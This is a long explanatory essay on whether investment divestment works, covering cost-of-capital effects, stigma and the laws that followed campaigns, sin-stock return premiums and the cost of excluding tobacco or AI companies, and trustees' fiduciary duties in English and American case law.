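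The Evidence-Based Investor reports that a rise of one percentage point in a heavy emitter's cost of capital is associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per $1 million of sales. That is only about 0.5% of the average for companies in the highest-emitting group, so if the more expensive capital also made the company shrink by more than 0.5%, its total emissions would fall. Hartzmark and Shue accept that capital can become so expensive that a polluter shrinks and eventually closes. Their warning is for investors who want companies to keep making products such as cement, but with lower emissions. It also assumes that companies react to divestment as they do to other changes in the cost of capital, since divestment did not cause the changes Hartzmark and Shue studied.

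Critics of divestment weaken their case when they argue both that it has no effect on companies and that it makes them dirtier. If divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, the 6.2 tonnes fall to about 27 kilograms per $1 million of sales.

Coal plants seem to have reacted in the opposite way, since they closed or emitted less when their owners lost access to banks. One likely reason is that a coal plant can't be made nearly as clean as a wind farm, so an owner short of money mainly has to choose between running it and closing it, whereas a cement maker can put off buying a better kiln. The other is that losing a fifth of one's new borrowing is far more serious than paying slightly more for it.

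### Where refusing money works

Financial pressure works best on a target that needs new money soon and has few other places to get it. Coal companies came close to fitting that description. Power plants are expensive to build and take decades to pay for themselves, and companies usually borrow the money through banks that already know them. A new bank has to investigate the borrower from scratch, and some lenders work only in one region or on one kind of loan. Shareholders are much easier to replace, because a buyer can take a seller's place in seconds. Companies that can pay for projects out of earnings are hard to pressure through either loans or shares.

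Refusing to buy newly issued shares can work for the same reason as refusing to lend, but only if nobody else steps in. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff give the example of a university invited to invest in a gas field, whose refusal could stop the project if no other investor is willing. They think such cases are becoming rarer as private investment funds grow. Berk and van Binsbergen go further and argue that refusing to finance a profitable project will rarely change anything, because plenty of other investors will want it. They would have socially minded investors fund useful projects that would lose money, because nobody else will. Their argument is persuasive for large, open markets, but the coal companies had trouble replacing their banks even though many of these companies were presumably still profitable.

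Stopping one gas field may not reduce the harm either. If gas becomes scarcer, power companies may burn more coal, or a state-owned producer that no university can invest in may sell more gas. A campaign that cuts off a single project therefore achieves less than one that cuts off most of an industry, as banks partly did with coal. A young company that relies on funding rounds is more exposed to financial pressure than an established one with large profits, but a single rich backer can replace everyone who refuses to invest.

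## Whether divestment changes opinion and law

Many campaigners never expected selling shares to hurt oil companies financially. McKibben hoped that if colleges and churches treated the companies as pariahs, the companies' hold on politicians in Washington would weaken. *Economics and Climate Justice Activism* found no significant financial damage from fossil fuel divestment but credited the movement with turning public opinion against the companies. This is the stigma argument, and it requires far fewer sellers than the leverage argument because a single well-publicized refusal can reach millions of voters.

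### From a refusal to a law

The argument has four steps. An institution publicly refuses to own an industry's shares, and people who hear about it think less of the industry. The industry then has more trouble recruiting staff and getting politicians to listen. Finally, legislators who no longer fear or respect the industry pass laws against it.

*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) describes the middle steps as the spread of a stigma, a label that leads people to see a company as fundamentally flawed, whatever its individual merits. Suppliers, customers and job applicants then avoid the company, as do politicians who might lose votes by associating with it. Ansar and colleagues thought this threatened fossil fuel companies far more than the loss of investors did. They did not expect it to destroy the industry, because companies work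 hard to shed such a label, but they expected a few companies to become scapegoats.

Each step needs its own evidence. News coverage can show that people had a chance to hear about a refusal, but showing that it changed their minds requires comparing people who heard about it with similar people who didn't. An oil company that had trouble recruiting would have to offer engineers higher salaries, and one that had trouble lobbying would get fewer meetings with ministers. The best evidence that campaigns led to laws would be that states with strong campaigns passed them sooner than otherwise similar states, or that legislators said the campaign had changed their votes. The fact that a law followed a campaign is much weaker evidence, because campaigners tend to choose industries that are already unpopular.

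### What the studies measured

There is good evidence that news coverage of climate change shifted during the fossil fuel divestment campaign. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used software to analyze about 42,000 articles published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015. They mapped the main people and issues in the debate and scored how central each issue was. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, the score for a carbon tax rose by 134% on average.

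Schifeling and Hoffman attribute the change to the radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes milder ones look reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in 1984, drawing on the civil rights movement, in which Martin Luther King came to seem moderate to white Americans once they had heard Malcolm X. McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One", which makes a carbon tax sound mild. But a demand can be too extreme to help. Schifeling and Hoffman report in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* that Naomi Klein's call to "shred capitalism" had far less effect on the debate.

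Their analysis can't separate the campaign's effect from that of other events in those years. Hurricane Sandy hit New York three months after McKibben's article appeared, and governments spent much of 2015 preparing for the Paris climate summit. Severe weather was one of the issues that became more central, more likely because of the hurricane than because of a dispute about endowments. Stranded assets also got more attention. Carbon Tracker had been warning investors about them since 2011, though the campaign probably made the idea famous. More coverage of a carbon tax also doesn't mean more votes for one, and Congress has never passed one.

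Four survey experiments in 2021, with nearly 4,000 participants in the United States, India and South Africa, tested whether news of divestment changes people's opinions. Most participants read a mock news article in which 1,000 organizations considered divesting from fossil fuels and either went ahead or did not. In the last experiment, some Americans watched a video by 350.org instead. People who learned that the organizations had divested generally believed that divestment was becoming more common, but they were no more likely to support climate policies and did not consistently think worse of fossil fuel companies. It made no difference whether the article described divestment as expensive, or whether businesses and religious groups had joined in.

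This is the most direct test of the second step, and the step failed it. But one article is little exposure compared with years of campaigning, and many people already have firm views about climate change. Voters may be easier to sway about an industry they know less well, such as frontier AI. A campaign might also influence investors or legislators without changing what the public thinks.

Bergman (2018), in *Impacts of the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement*, studied the movement's influence by reviewing the literature and interviewing twelve people, mostly activists and people in finance. An officer at a charitable trust said that many fund managers would probably not attend the trust's events on the subject if students and others had not raised it. A consultant thought the campaigners were "a group of people talking to themselves". The chair of an advocacy group said that activists had embarrassed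 the finance sector, but that this had not reduced emissions. Bergman concluded that the indirect effects were significant, but warned that most research on the movement is sympathetic to it and may overstate its impact.

Bergman's most convincing evidence is about the campaign's effect on the campaigners. Several interviewees said that students had become more politically active through the campaign, and one had seen people continue organizing after they left university. A campaign could therefore help change the law years later by training activists, even if the public never noticed the divestment.

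Universities can also divest, fully or partly, in ways that create little stigma. Dordi, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Framing divestment*, analyzed 3,474 news articles from a decade of campus campaigns and found that universities reframed students' demands. For example, a university might announce a plan for a carbon-neutral portfolio, which may reduce its oil holdings without declaring the oil industry unacceptable.

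The evidence is thinnest on recruitment and lobbying. Ansar and colleagues cite Motorola, which left the defense business because of bad press, and Revlon, which left South Africa after customers threatened a boycott. The pressure in both cases came from journalists and customers, so the examples show that stigma can hurt a company but not that investors can create it.

Stigma can also fade. *How Effective Is the Fossil-Fuel Divestment Movement?*, a review of 69 articles by Pereira, Pauw and Höffken, reports that the fossil-fuel industry's reputation has recovered amid geopolitical instability and renewed climate denial. If so, campaigners may have only a few years to turn public disapproval into law. The review also found large gaps in how researchers define and measure the movement's success.

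### Four laws

Ansar and colleagues wrote that "almost every" campaign they reviewed had succeeded in lobbying for restrictive laws. Ansar's co-author Ben Caldecott told the press that this was true "in every case", according to Mongabay's *Divestment campaign could cause considerable damage to fossil fuel industry* (2013). But their own table of nine earlier campaigns lists a restrictive law or tax for only four: alcohol, tobacco, Darfur and South Africa. Governments were taxing alcohol centuries before anyone campaigned for divestment from breweries. The Darfur law, which Congress passed in 2007, was largely about allowing American states to divest, and Asian oil companies kept producing oil in Sudan. Their claim therefore rests mainly on tobacco and South Africa.

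| Legal change | Divestment that came before it | Did divestment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, 1986 | Churches from 1980; states and cities from the early 1980s | Plausible |
| US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, 1969 law | No organized campaign | No, because the law came first |
| Cigarette taxes since the 1980s | A few medical bodies from 1981 | Asserted, with little evidence |
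| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Norway's oil fund in 2005; a Belgian ban on investment in 2007 | Plausible, but probably a small part |
| Ireland's Fossil Fuel Divestment Act, 2018 | Campaign for the law from 2016 | Yes, but the law covers only the state's own fund |

The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, steel and uranium. President Reagan vetoed it, and in the autumn of 1986 Congress overrode him by 313 to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate. The divestment campaign had already been active for years. In 1980, churches had pledged to withdraw $250 million from banks with ties to South Africa. In 1983, Massachusetts ordered its public pension funds to divest, and other states and dozens of cities followed. These state and city decisions made local politicians, some of them Republicans, take a public position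 on apartheid. The Act's ban on new investment also resembled what campaigners had asked of universities and pension funds.

Other causes were at least as important. Ron Dellums, a congressman from California, proposed measures against American investment in South Africa in 1972, but they made little progress for more than a decade. Then American television showed police violence during the township uprising. From November 1984, protesters sought arrest outside the South African embassy in Washington, and Tutu received the Nobel Peace Prize that December. Republicans had a Senate majority to defend in the elections of November 1986, and many did not want to appear to support apartheid. The divestment campaign probably made the Act somewhat stronger or earlier, but nobody can say by how much. Harvard and Columbia, whose sales researchers often treat as a tipping point, sold their shares in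 1986 and 1987, according to Ansar and colleagues, probably too late to have much influence on the vote.

The claim about tobacco is much weaker. Ansar and colleagues attribute the 1969 law that took cigarette advertisements off American television and radio to the industry's stigma. Stigma may have led to the law, but it can't have come from divestment, because doctors didn't persuade the American Medical Association to sell its tobacco shares until 1981. The Surgeon General's report of 1964 is a far better explanation. California's voters also raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack in 1988, before Harvard sold its shares.

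In the 1990s, regulation also contributed to divestment. Several public pension funds sold their tobacco shares in part because the US Food and Drug Administration had moved toward stricter regulation in 1994, which made the industry's profits less certain. Kemp and colleagues say that tobacco taxes and advertising rules are partly due to investor campaigns, but cite no evidence. Meir Statman, whom Ansar and colleagues quote, claims more modestly that calls for divestment served as "banners" that rallied people to political action. That is plausible, but lawsuits, medical research and the industry's own leaked documents could rally people too. Only about 80 of roughly 1,000 large funds and institutions ever sold substantial tobacco holdings, so an industry can evidently become stigmatized while most investors keep its shares.

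Investors acted before the convention on cluster munitions. Norway's oil fund excluded several makers in 2005, and Belgium banned the weapons in 2006 and investment in their makers the next year. But the war in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 probably mattered more. Israel scattered millions of small bombs over the south of the country, and many lay unexploded in fields and villages when families returned. Talks within the existing United Nations framework on conventional weapons failed that November, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo to negotiate separately. They agreed on the treaty in May 2008. Norway's government owned the fund and also started the negotiations, so the exclusions and the treaty may both have happened because Norwegian politicians objected to the weapons.

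The treaty then made exclusion easier, since an investor could cite international law instead of defending a moral judgment. It also seems to have had some effect in countries that never joined. Textron, the last American company to make cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop. Despite the stigma, the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

Ireland is the clearest example of a climate campaign that changed the law. Trócaire, an aid agency founded by the country's Catholic bishops, backed the campaign for the Fossil Fuel Divestment Act, which parliament adopted in July 2018. According to *Voice Through Divestment*, the Act required the state's investment fund to divest from companies that earn more than 20% of their revenue from exploring for, extracting or refining fossil fuels. The fund held shares worth €72 million in 38 such companies and had sold them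 by early January 2019. The Act made the state divest on a large scale, but it did not stop anyone from drilling for oil or burning it. Ireland did stop issuing new exploration licenses in 2021, which fits the stigma argument, but the Green Party had joined the government the year before, which could also explain the change.

### Laws against divestment

Divestment can also provoke laws against it. In 2021 Texas told state funds to sell their shares in financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and barred many public bodies from giving large contracts to companies that discriminate against the gun industry. Other states passed similar laws, modeled on earlier ones against boycotts of Israel. In 2024 a Texas fund that supports public schools withdrew about $8.5 billion from BlackRock, roughly a hundred times the value of the shares Ireland had sold.

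BlackRock was an odd target, because it was one of the largest shareholders in American oil companies. Haines's term for this is a negative radical flank effect, in which opponents hold moderates responsible for what radicals demand. But student campaigners were not the only cause of the Texas laws, since conservatives were also angry about banks' climate pledges. Quigley and colleagues report that opponents of divestment at Cambridge had warned it would politicize the endowment and set a precedent for other causes. Texas politicians used the campaigners' tactic with public money, for the opposite cause.

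The return of arms makers to European funds is harder for campaigners to explain as a backlash. Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Swedish bank SEB decided to let some of its funds buy shares in defense companies again. Allianz Global Investors, a large German fund manager, relaxed its exclusions in 2025. In 2026, a government committee proposed readmitting some makers of nuclear weapons to Norway's oil fund. These investors had come to see weapons as something Europe needed and were not trying to punish anybody, and the old stigma faded quickly.

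Stigma tends to last longer once it has become law. Several universities that had sold their tobacco shares later seem to have acquired some again through pooled funds, but cigarette advertisements did not return to American television. European funds that resumed investing in arms makers have generally still excluded those that make mines or cluster munitions, which treaties forbid. Governments can leave treaties, however, and in March 2025 Lithuania, which borders Russia's Kaliningrad region, left the convention on cluster munitions.

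## What ethical exclusion costs in returns

Exclusion costs an investor money when the shares she gives up would have earned more than what she buys instead. In theory, this should happen when divestment lowers a share price. Buyers then pay less for the same future profits, so their return rises with the company's cost of capital. In the earlier tobacco example, both went from 8% to 10% as the price fell from $30 to $24. A campaigner therefore can't claim both that divestment greatly raises companies' cost of capital and that investors can stay away for decades at no cost.

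The cost of divesting also depends on timing. An investor who sells at $30, before everyone else, avoids the fall to $24. If she then earns 8% elsewhere, someone who kept the shares and reinvested every dividend at 10% would need about twelve years to catch up with her. An investor who joins the campaign late sells at $24 and gives up the 10% return.

### The price of sin

Economists have mostly tested the theory on sin stocks, shares in widely shunned businesses, usually tobacco, alcohol or gambling. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) identified 193 such companies in the American stock market between 1926 and 2006. Institutions owned about 23% of a typical sin company's shares, compared with 28% for similar companies. Mutual funds and hedge funds did not avoid the shares, so the gap came from institutions such as pension funds and universities, which have more to fear from protesters.

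Hong and Kacperczyk built a portfolio that gave every sin stock the same weight, and subtracted the return on companies that sell food, soft drinks, entertainment, meals and hotel rooms. They then adjusted for the movement of the whole market and for the higher returns that tend to come from small companies, companies whose shares are cheap relative to their assets, and companies whose shares have recently risen. From 1965 to 2006, the sin stocks still earned 0.26 percentage points a month more, or about 3% a year. A second method, which compared individual companies, gave 0.29 points a month.

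Besides shunning, legal risk or luck could explain the premium. Until tobacco companies settled with American state governments in 1997, lawsuits threatened them with enormous losses, so buyers may have wanted a higher return for the risk. The companies may also have done better in court than investors expected. Without tobacco, the premium was still 2.5% a year. But Hong and Kacperczyk concede that gambling companies, which made up almost half of their sample, may have been lucky too, since 26 states had joined Nevada and Atlantic City in legalizing casinos by 1999.

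Equal weighting adds to this problem because a small casino affects the result as much as Philip Morris does. Alpha Architect's *daily academic alpha sin stock premiums* (2016) reports that Adamsson and Hoepner re-examined the premium and found that it disappeared when they weighted companies by size and compared them with others in related sectors. Their size-weighted result is more relevant to a pension fund, which usually holds far more of a large company than of a small one.

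### Shunned or just profitable?

*Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) found that a portfolio of American alcohol, tobacco and weapons shares, weighted by company size, earned a premium from July 1963 to December 2016. It returned 0.47 percentage points a month more than its sensitivity to the market would predict. Blitz and Fabozzi then adjusted for two patterns that economists had only recently added to their standard models. Very profitable companies tend to earn their shareholders more, whatever they sell, and so do companies that invest cautiously. After this adjustment, the remaining premium was too small to distinguish from zero. In Europe the premium turned negative, and in Japan there was no significant premium even before the adjustment.

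A cigarette company makes large profits and builds few new factories, so on this account its shares do well for the same reason as a profitable soap maker's. Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable* reports a similar result from a separate test by Richey, in which the premium fell from between 2.5% and 2.9% a year to 0.1% once Richey accounted for profitability and investment.

A fund that drops its tobacco shares and spreads the money over everything else will still end up with slightly fewer profitable, cautious companies, and Blitz and Fabozzi expect its return to fall. But they point out that the fund can make up for this by buying more shares in other such companies.

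The formula behind Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate also suggests that shunning explains very little of the premium. Alcohol, tobacco and weapons averaged 2.5% of the American market in Blitz and Fabozzi's data. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an estimate that about 12% of professionally managed money in the United States followed some kind of social screen in 2001. If investors with 12% of the market's money refused these shares, and the correlation with other shares was as low as 0.7, the formula would give a premium of about 0.01 percentage points a year. But the premium Hong and Kacperczyk found in 2009 matched the predictions of other models, including one adapted from Heinkel and colleagues. The models differ in how readily the remaining investors take up shares that others refuse.

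In *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, Luo and Balvers (2014) argue that other investors are very reluctant to buy boycotted shares. In their model, those who do buy them end up with too much of one kind of risk, so they want a higher return on any other share that adds to it. A boycott of brewers could therefore raise the cost of capital of a food company that buys the same grain, even if no one boycotts the food company. Using alcohol, coal and tobacco companies, Luo and Balvers estimated the reward for this risk between 1999 and 2012 at 1.33 percentage points a month, or about 16% a year, which is twice the reward for ordinary market risk.

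This premium is too large to be believable as a lasting reward. Luo and Balvers compared their model only with older ones that leave out profitability and investment, so their boycott premium may largely be the one that Blitz and Fabozzi explained with those two factors. Their estimate also differed by 0.56 points a month from what the boycotted shares earned. The idea that a boycott can affect companies outside its target is more convincing than the estimate.

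More recent evidence concerns shares that ethical investors favor rather than exclude. According to *Propensity score with factor loadings* (2025), European companies with strong environmental commitments had lower returns right after the Paris Agreement because investors were willing to earn less from greener companies. This explanation fits the theory, but the timing fits less well, since a rush to buy green shares should first raise their prices, giving their owners a gain, and lower returns only later.

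### What actual exclusions have cost

Norway's oil fund publishes an estimate of how its exclusions affect returns, comparing its share index with the same index before exclusions. Over the twelve years to 2017, its bans on products such as tobacco and weapons lowered the index's return by 0.10 percentage points a year, according to CIO's *Tobacco, Weapons Exclusions Reduce Norway Fund’s Returns*. Its exclusions for bad conduct raised the return by 0.04 points a year. For every $1 million in shares, the product bans cost the fund about $1,000 a year, and the conduct exclusions earned back about $400. The gain may have come from avoiding badly run companies, if those that pollute or pay bribes also tend to be badly run, but it could easily be chance.

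Such estimates depend heavily on the period they cover. The total loss over those twelve years came to 1.6 percentage points. A year earlier the fund had put it at 1.1 points, IPE reported, so a single year raised the estimate by almost half.

The estimated cost of excluding companies with South African ties depends on the period. *Financial Implications of South Africa Divestment* (Ramaan, 2008) summarizes a 1986 study by the economists Blake Grossman and William Sharpe, which found that these companies had returned 0.77% more than others, after allowing for other differences. The gap was 2.05% between 1960 and 1975, when few investors had divested. Between 1975 and 1983, as the campaign grew, the companies did slightly worse than others, though the difference was not statistically significant. The companies' business elsewhere is a likelier explanation for this change than the campaign.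 Theory predicts lower returns while a campaign is pushing share prices down, but Teoh and colleagues found hardly any effect on prices. Grossman and Sharpe also calculated that switching a $1 billion portfolio to companies without South African ties could incur one-time trading costs of as little as 0.41%, or $4.1 million.

A loss of billions of dollars can be small relative to a large fund. CalPERS's advisers estimated that its tobacco ban cost billions, but it is one of the largest pension funds in the United States. A fund that averages $200 billion and loses $3 billion over fifteen years loses about 0.1% a year. CalPERS was also unlucky to decide to sell in 2000, when lawsuits had made tobacco shares unusually cheap.

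Quigley and colleagues found little evidence that a global portfolio without fossil fuels would earn less, but they reported that full divestment would cost Cambridge's endowment fund about £40 million a year. Cambridge invested through outside managers who had beaten the market by 1.2% a year, and its investment office said it would have to give up this approach to be sure of holding no fossil fuels. The £40 million is roughly that 1.2% applied to the whole £3.5 billion fund. Fossil fuel shares made up 2.8% of the fund. If they had earned 2.5 percentage points a year more than everything else, losing them would have cost only about £2.5 million a year.

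Almost all of the estimated cost therefore came from the way Cambridge invested. The estimate assumes that the managers would have kept beating the market and that Cambridge could not have found equally good ones willing to avoid fossil fuels. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the office that made them was defending its own approach. Still, changing how the money is managed can cost more than losing the excluded shares. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff write that funds with ethical screens usually charge more, and an investor pays a fund's fee on everything in it. On a $1 billion portfolio, an additional fee of 0.1% costs $1 million a year, which can easily be more than the lost returns on a few tobacco shares.

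### From 1% in tobacco to a third in technology

Leaving fees aside, the yearly cost of an exclusion is roughly

Annual cost ≈ *w* × (*e* − *r*)

where *w* is the excluded share of the portfolio, *e* is the return on the excluded shares and *r* is the return on the rest. If a fund has 1% of its money in tobacco and tobacco shares earn 2.5 percentage points more than the others, excluding them costs 0.025 points a year, or $250,000 on $1 billion. Even if the largest estimates of the sin-stock premium are right, the cost is small because the holding is small.

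Technology companies are a much larger part of most portfolios. At the end of 2025, seven of them (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) made up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500. The Norwegian fund invests across many more countries, so they make up a smaller share of its holdings. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for $103 billion of the fund's $1.9 trillion in June 2025, or 5.4%. Parliament suspended new exclusions that November, partly so the fund would not have to sell these three companies.

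| Excluded holding | If it beats the rest by 2.5 points | If it beats the rest by 10 points | If it trails the rest by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1% of the portfolio | Lose 0.025 points | Lose 0.1 points | Gain 0.2 points |
| Three technology companies, 5.4% | Lose 0.14 points | Lose 0.54 points | Gain 1.1 points |
| Several technology companies, one third | Lose 0.83 points | Lose 3.3 points | Gain 6.7 points |

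Suppose an ordinary $1 billion fund earns 8% a year for ten years, and the excluded shares beat the rest by 2.5 points a year. A fund that avoids tobacco would end up about $5 million behind, and one that avoids technology, a third of the ordinary fund's holdings, would end up about $160 million behind.

Funds with ethical screens usually hold these technology companies too. *Measuring Sustainability Intention of ESG Fund Disclosure using Few-Shot Learning* (2024) quotes the prospectus of one such fund, iShares ESG Aware MSCI USA. The fund starts from an index of American shares and removes tobacco companies, makers of controversial weapons, producers and retailers of civilian firearms, and some fossil fuel companies. None of these rules excludes Nvidia or Microsoft. They can increase a fund's stake in AI, because the fund puts the money into the companies that remain. If AI companies make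 up 30% of an index and a fund removes other companies that make up 10%, AI companies make up a third of what is left.

Of the earlier campaigns, only the one against apartheid asked investors to give up a part of their portfolios comparable to what excluding AI might require, because many of the largest American companies did business in South Africa. But those companies came from many industries, so a fund could often replace them with similar companies that had no ties to the country. The cost of excluding AI would depend on how broadly a fund defined the industry. Excluding only the companies that build frontier models would affect far less of the portfolio than also excluding their chip suppliers and main backers. The fund would also have trouble replacing what it sold. A fund that excludes tobacco can buy soap makers instead of cigarette makers, but few large companies have profits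 that depend on AI in the same way as Nvidia's.

The recent success of AI shares is weak evidence of what excluding them would cost in future. Alphabet's price had risen by 51% in 2025 by the time Norway suspended exclusions, while Amazon's had risen by only 9%. The Norwegian fund's shares returned 19.3% overall that year, according to European Pensions' *NBIM posts 15.1 per cent return in 2025*, so avoiding Alphabet would have been expensive, while avoiding Amazon might have raised the fund's return. AI shares also don't offer a premium for being shunned, because investors have been eager to own them. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market* (2026) suggests that investors' objections could affect returns on shares exposed to AI risk, as they may have done with sin stocks, but many more investors would have to object first.

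A more ordinary reason to expect AI shares to earn more is that they are risky. In Hong and Kacperczyk's data for 1926 to 2006, when the market moved by 1%, chip makers' shares typically moved by 1.37% and tobacco shares by 0.63%. If investors demand 6 percentage points a year more from shares than from safe assets, they should want about 2.2 points more from chip makers than from the average share. An investor who excludes chip makers gives up that extra return in exchange for a steadier portfolio.

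If AI shares fell by half and everything else stayed level, a fund with a third of its money in them would lose about 17%, and a fund that had excluded them would lose nothing. The risk of such a fall gives investors no reason to avoid AI shares once prices have fallen, which limits its use to campaigners as an argument for divestment. The warning about stranded assets has the same limit.

Exclusion also leaves an investor relatively poor if AI companies become enormously profitable. A charity that works on the dangers of AI could need money most at that time.

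## Whether trustees may divest on ethical grounds

A trustee who gives up returns for an ethical reason is usually giving up somebody else's money. She has a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to manage that money loyally and prudently for them. Loyalty requires her to act for the sake of the people or the purpose the money is meant to serve. If she sells the fund's tobacco shares because she hates smoking, she may be disloyal even if she replaces them sensibly. Prudence requires her to invest with care, which usually means taking advice and spreading the money over many investments. Putting everything into one promising company would be imprudent even if her motives were loyal.

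The rules differ between funds because the money serves different ends. A pension fund holds money that workers have earned and will live on. A charity has a purpose instead of owners, and some investments may work against that purpose. A government fund has to obey its legislature, which can require or forbid divestment.

### Three English cases

The leading English case on pension funds, Cowan v Scargill (1985), arose from an attempt to protect the coal industry. The mineworkers' pension fund had £3 billion and ten trustees, five from the National Coal Board, which ran the mines, and five from the miners' union. The union wanted the fund to stop investing overseas, gradually sell its existing overseas investments, and withdraw from industries that competed with coal. The board's trustees sued. Arthur Scargill, the union's leader, argued his side's case himself and lost.

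The judge, Robert Megarry, held that the members' best interests are normally their best financial interests. Trustees might personally object to investing in South Africa, tobacco or arms, but they could not turn down better investments for that reason. He accepted that it would be hard in practice to criticize trustees for choosing an alternative that was just as good for the members. He also accepted that if all the members were adults who condemned alcohol, for example, they might be better off with less money from a source they approved of, but he expected such cases to be very rare.

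In 2014 the Law Commission, which reviews English law, said that pension trustees may act on an ethical concern if they have good reason to think that the members share it and if the decision does not risk significant financial detriment. Few large pension funds could show that every member agreed, so this test is more usable than one requiring unanimity. Under it, a small industry such as tobacco would be much easier to exclude than one that makes up a third of the portfolio. But the test does not require anyone to divest. Two members of the British universities' pension fund tried to sue its directors over its fossil fuel investments and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2023, largely because they had brought the wrong kind of claim.

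Harries v Church Commissioners (1992) concerned a charity. Richard Harries, the Bishop of Oxford, argued that the commissioners, who invest money for the Church of England, should avoid anything incompatible with promoting the Christian faith, even at a financial cost. Most of the money paid for the clergy's stipends, pensions and housing. The commissioners already refused to invest in arms, gambling, alcohol, tobacco and businesses in South Africa. These exclusions covered about 13% of listed British companies by value, according to an article from the Cambridge University Law Society.

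The judge, Donald Nicholls, upheld the commissioners' policy and declined to make them go further. He thought charities should normally seek the best return but allowed three exceptions, which Maloney and James list in *Responsible investment by charities*. A charity could exclude an investment that directly conflicted with its purpose, as tobacco shares would for a cancer research charity. It could exclude one that might drive away donors or the people it helped, after weighing that danger against the financial risk. It could also exclude investments on moral grounds if this did not risk significant financial detriment. But trustees could not use investments "as a means for making moral statements" at the charity's expense.

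The Cambridge University Law Society article finds the commissioners' 13% exclusion hard to reconcile with Cowan, because trustees who rule out whole industries in advance may miss the most profitable investments. A Scottish court had found Edinburgh's council in breach of trust for deciding in advance to withdraw trust money from companies with South African ties. The cases are easier to reconcile if the test is whether the trustees considered the cost. The commissioners had considered whether the large market left to them was adequate, while the council had simply applied its political policy to the trusts. The article adds that beneficiaries can seldom prove that an ethical decision lost them money, so trustees who break the rules often escape liability.

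Lawyers disagreed for thirty years about whether a charity had to avoid investments that directly conflicted with its purpose or was merely allowed to. In *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (2022), the trustees of the Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust, two Sainsbury family charities that work mainly on the environment and on helping people in need, asked the High Court to settle the question. They wanted to align their investments with the Paris Agreement. Doing so would rule out more than half of all publicly traded companies. They aimed to earn four percentage points a year more than inflation, but accepted that they could not accurately estimate what the exclusions would cost.

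The judge, Michael Green, approved the policy and held that charities may choose whether to exclude investments that conflict with their purposes. Unless its governing document says otherwise, even a cancer charity may own tobacco shares, though anyone who accepts the taint argument would object. He thought trustees would find an absolute duty to avoid such conflicts hard to follow except in simple cases. The Charity Commission's *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case* reproduces his test. Trustees who reasonably believe that an investment may conflict with the charity's purposes should weigh how likely and serious the conflict is against how likely and serious the financial loss is. They may take into account lost donations and damage to the charity's reputation. They should be careful about acting on purely moral grounds, because supporters may legitimately disagree.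 If they weigh all this properly, a court can't fault them merely because it would have decided differently.

The Ashden Trust had about £42 million, and the policy covered roughly 85% of it. If the exclusions lowered the return by one percentage point, the trust would lose about £360,000 a year, a fifth of the grants it approved in 2019–20. Its trustees could reasonably accept that loss to avoid owning companies that worsen the problem their grants are meant to solve. A charity for retired musicians would find that loss much harder to justify. The two trusts had kept a single share in each of several fossil fuel companies so they could still press those companies at shareholder meetings.

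*Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, concludes that the ruling gives trustees more discretion than lawyers had thought they had. The Charity Commission maintained that the ruling clarified the law without fundamentally changing it. The note is closer to the truth in practice, since Nicholls expected his exceptions to be rare and approved a policy that excluded 13% of the British market. But Maloney and James observe that the ruling leaves unclear how thoroughly trustees must investigate the likely cost.

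### American pension funds

In 1986 Baltimore passed ordinances requiring its employees' pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The funds' trustees sued, arguing that the city was forcing them to break their duties. In 1989 Maryland's highest court upheld the ordinances because the expected cost was too small to make divestment imprudent. The ruling is a precedent only in Maryland, and it would be less helpful to trustees who divested on their own initiative, because the Baltimore trustees were carrying out a city's law.

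Cities and states have this freedom because the main federal pension law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), does not cover their funds. Roll Call's *Labor Department finds compromise in ESG investment rule* (2022) notes this exemption for state-run pensions. The exemption allowed the Massachusetts order on South Africa and the Texas law against boycotts of energy companies.

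ERISA, which governs most private employers' plans, is much stricter. It requires those in charge to act only to provide benefits to members and pay the plan's reasonable expenses. Many of these plans are 401(k)s, in which each worker has an account and chooses from a menu of funds. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, ruled against American Airlines over its 401(k) plans. Proskauer's *401(k) Plan Fiduciaries Breached ERISA’s Duty of Loyalty by Allowing ESG Interests* (2025) explains that the company had let its own environmental, social and governance (ESG) interests, and those of the investment manager, BlackRock, influence how it ran the plans. PLANSPONSOR's *American Airlines Failed to Protect Workers’ 401(k)s in ESG Case* quotes O'Connor's view that ERISA forbids pursuing a non-financial interest "no matter how noble" the aim.

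The judge found a breach of loyalty but not of prudence, because the company had followed the usual practice in the industry. Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025) reports that he awarded no damages in September 2025, since nobody had proved a loss. But he issued a permanent injunction to keep non-financial aims out of how the plans are managed and their shares are voted. The case was not about divestment, and it is at least as worrying for investors who prefer engagement as for those who divest. A pension fund that keeps its oil shares to vote for lower emissions also needs a financial reason for its votes. However, this was one trial judge's decision, and Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026) describes the law on ESG factors in pension plans as still evolving.

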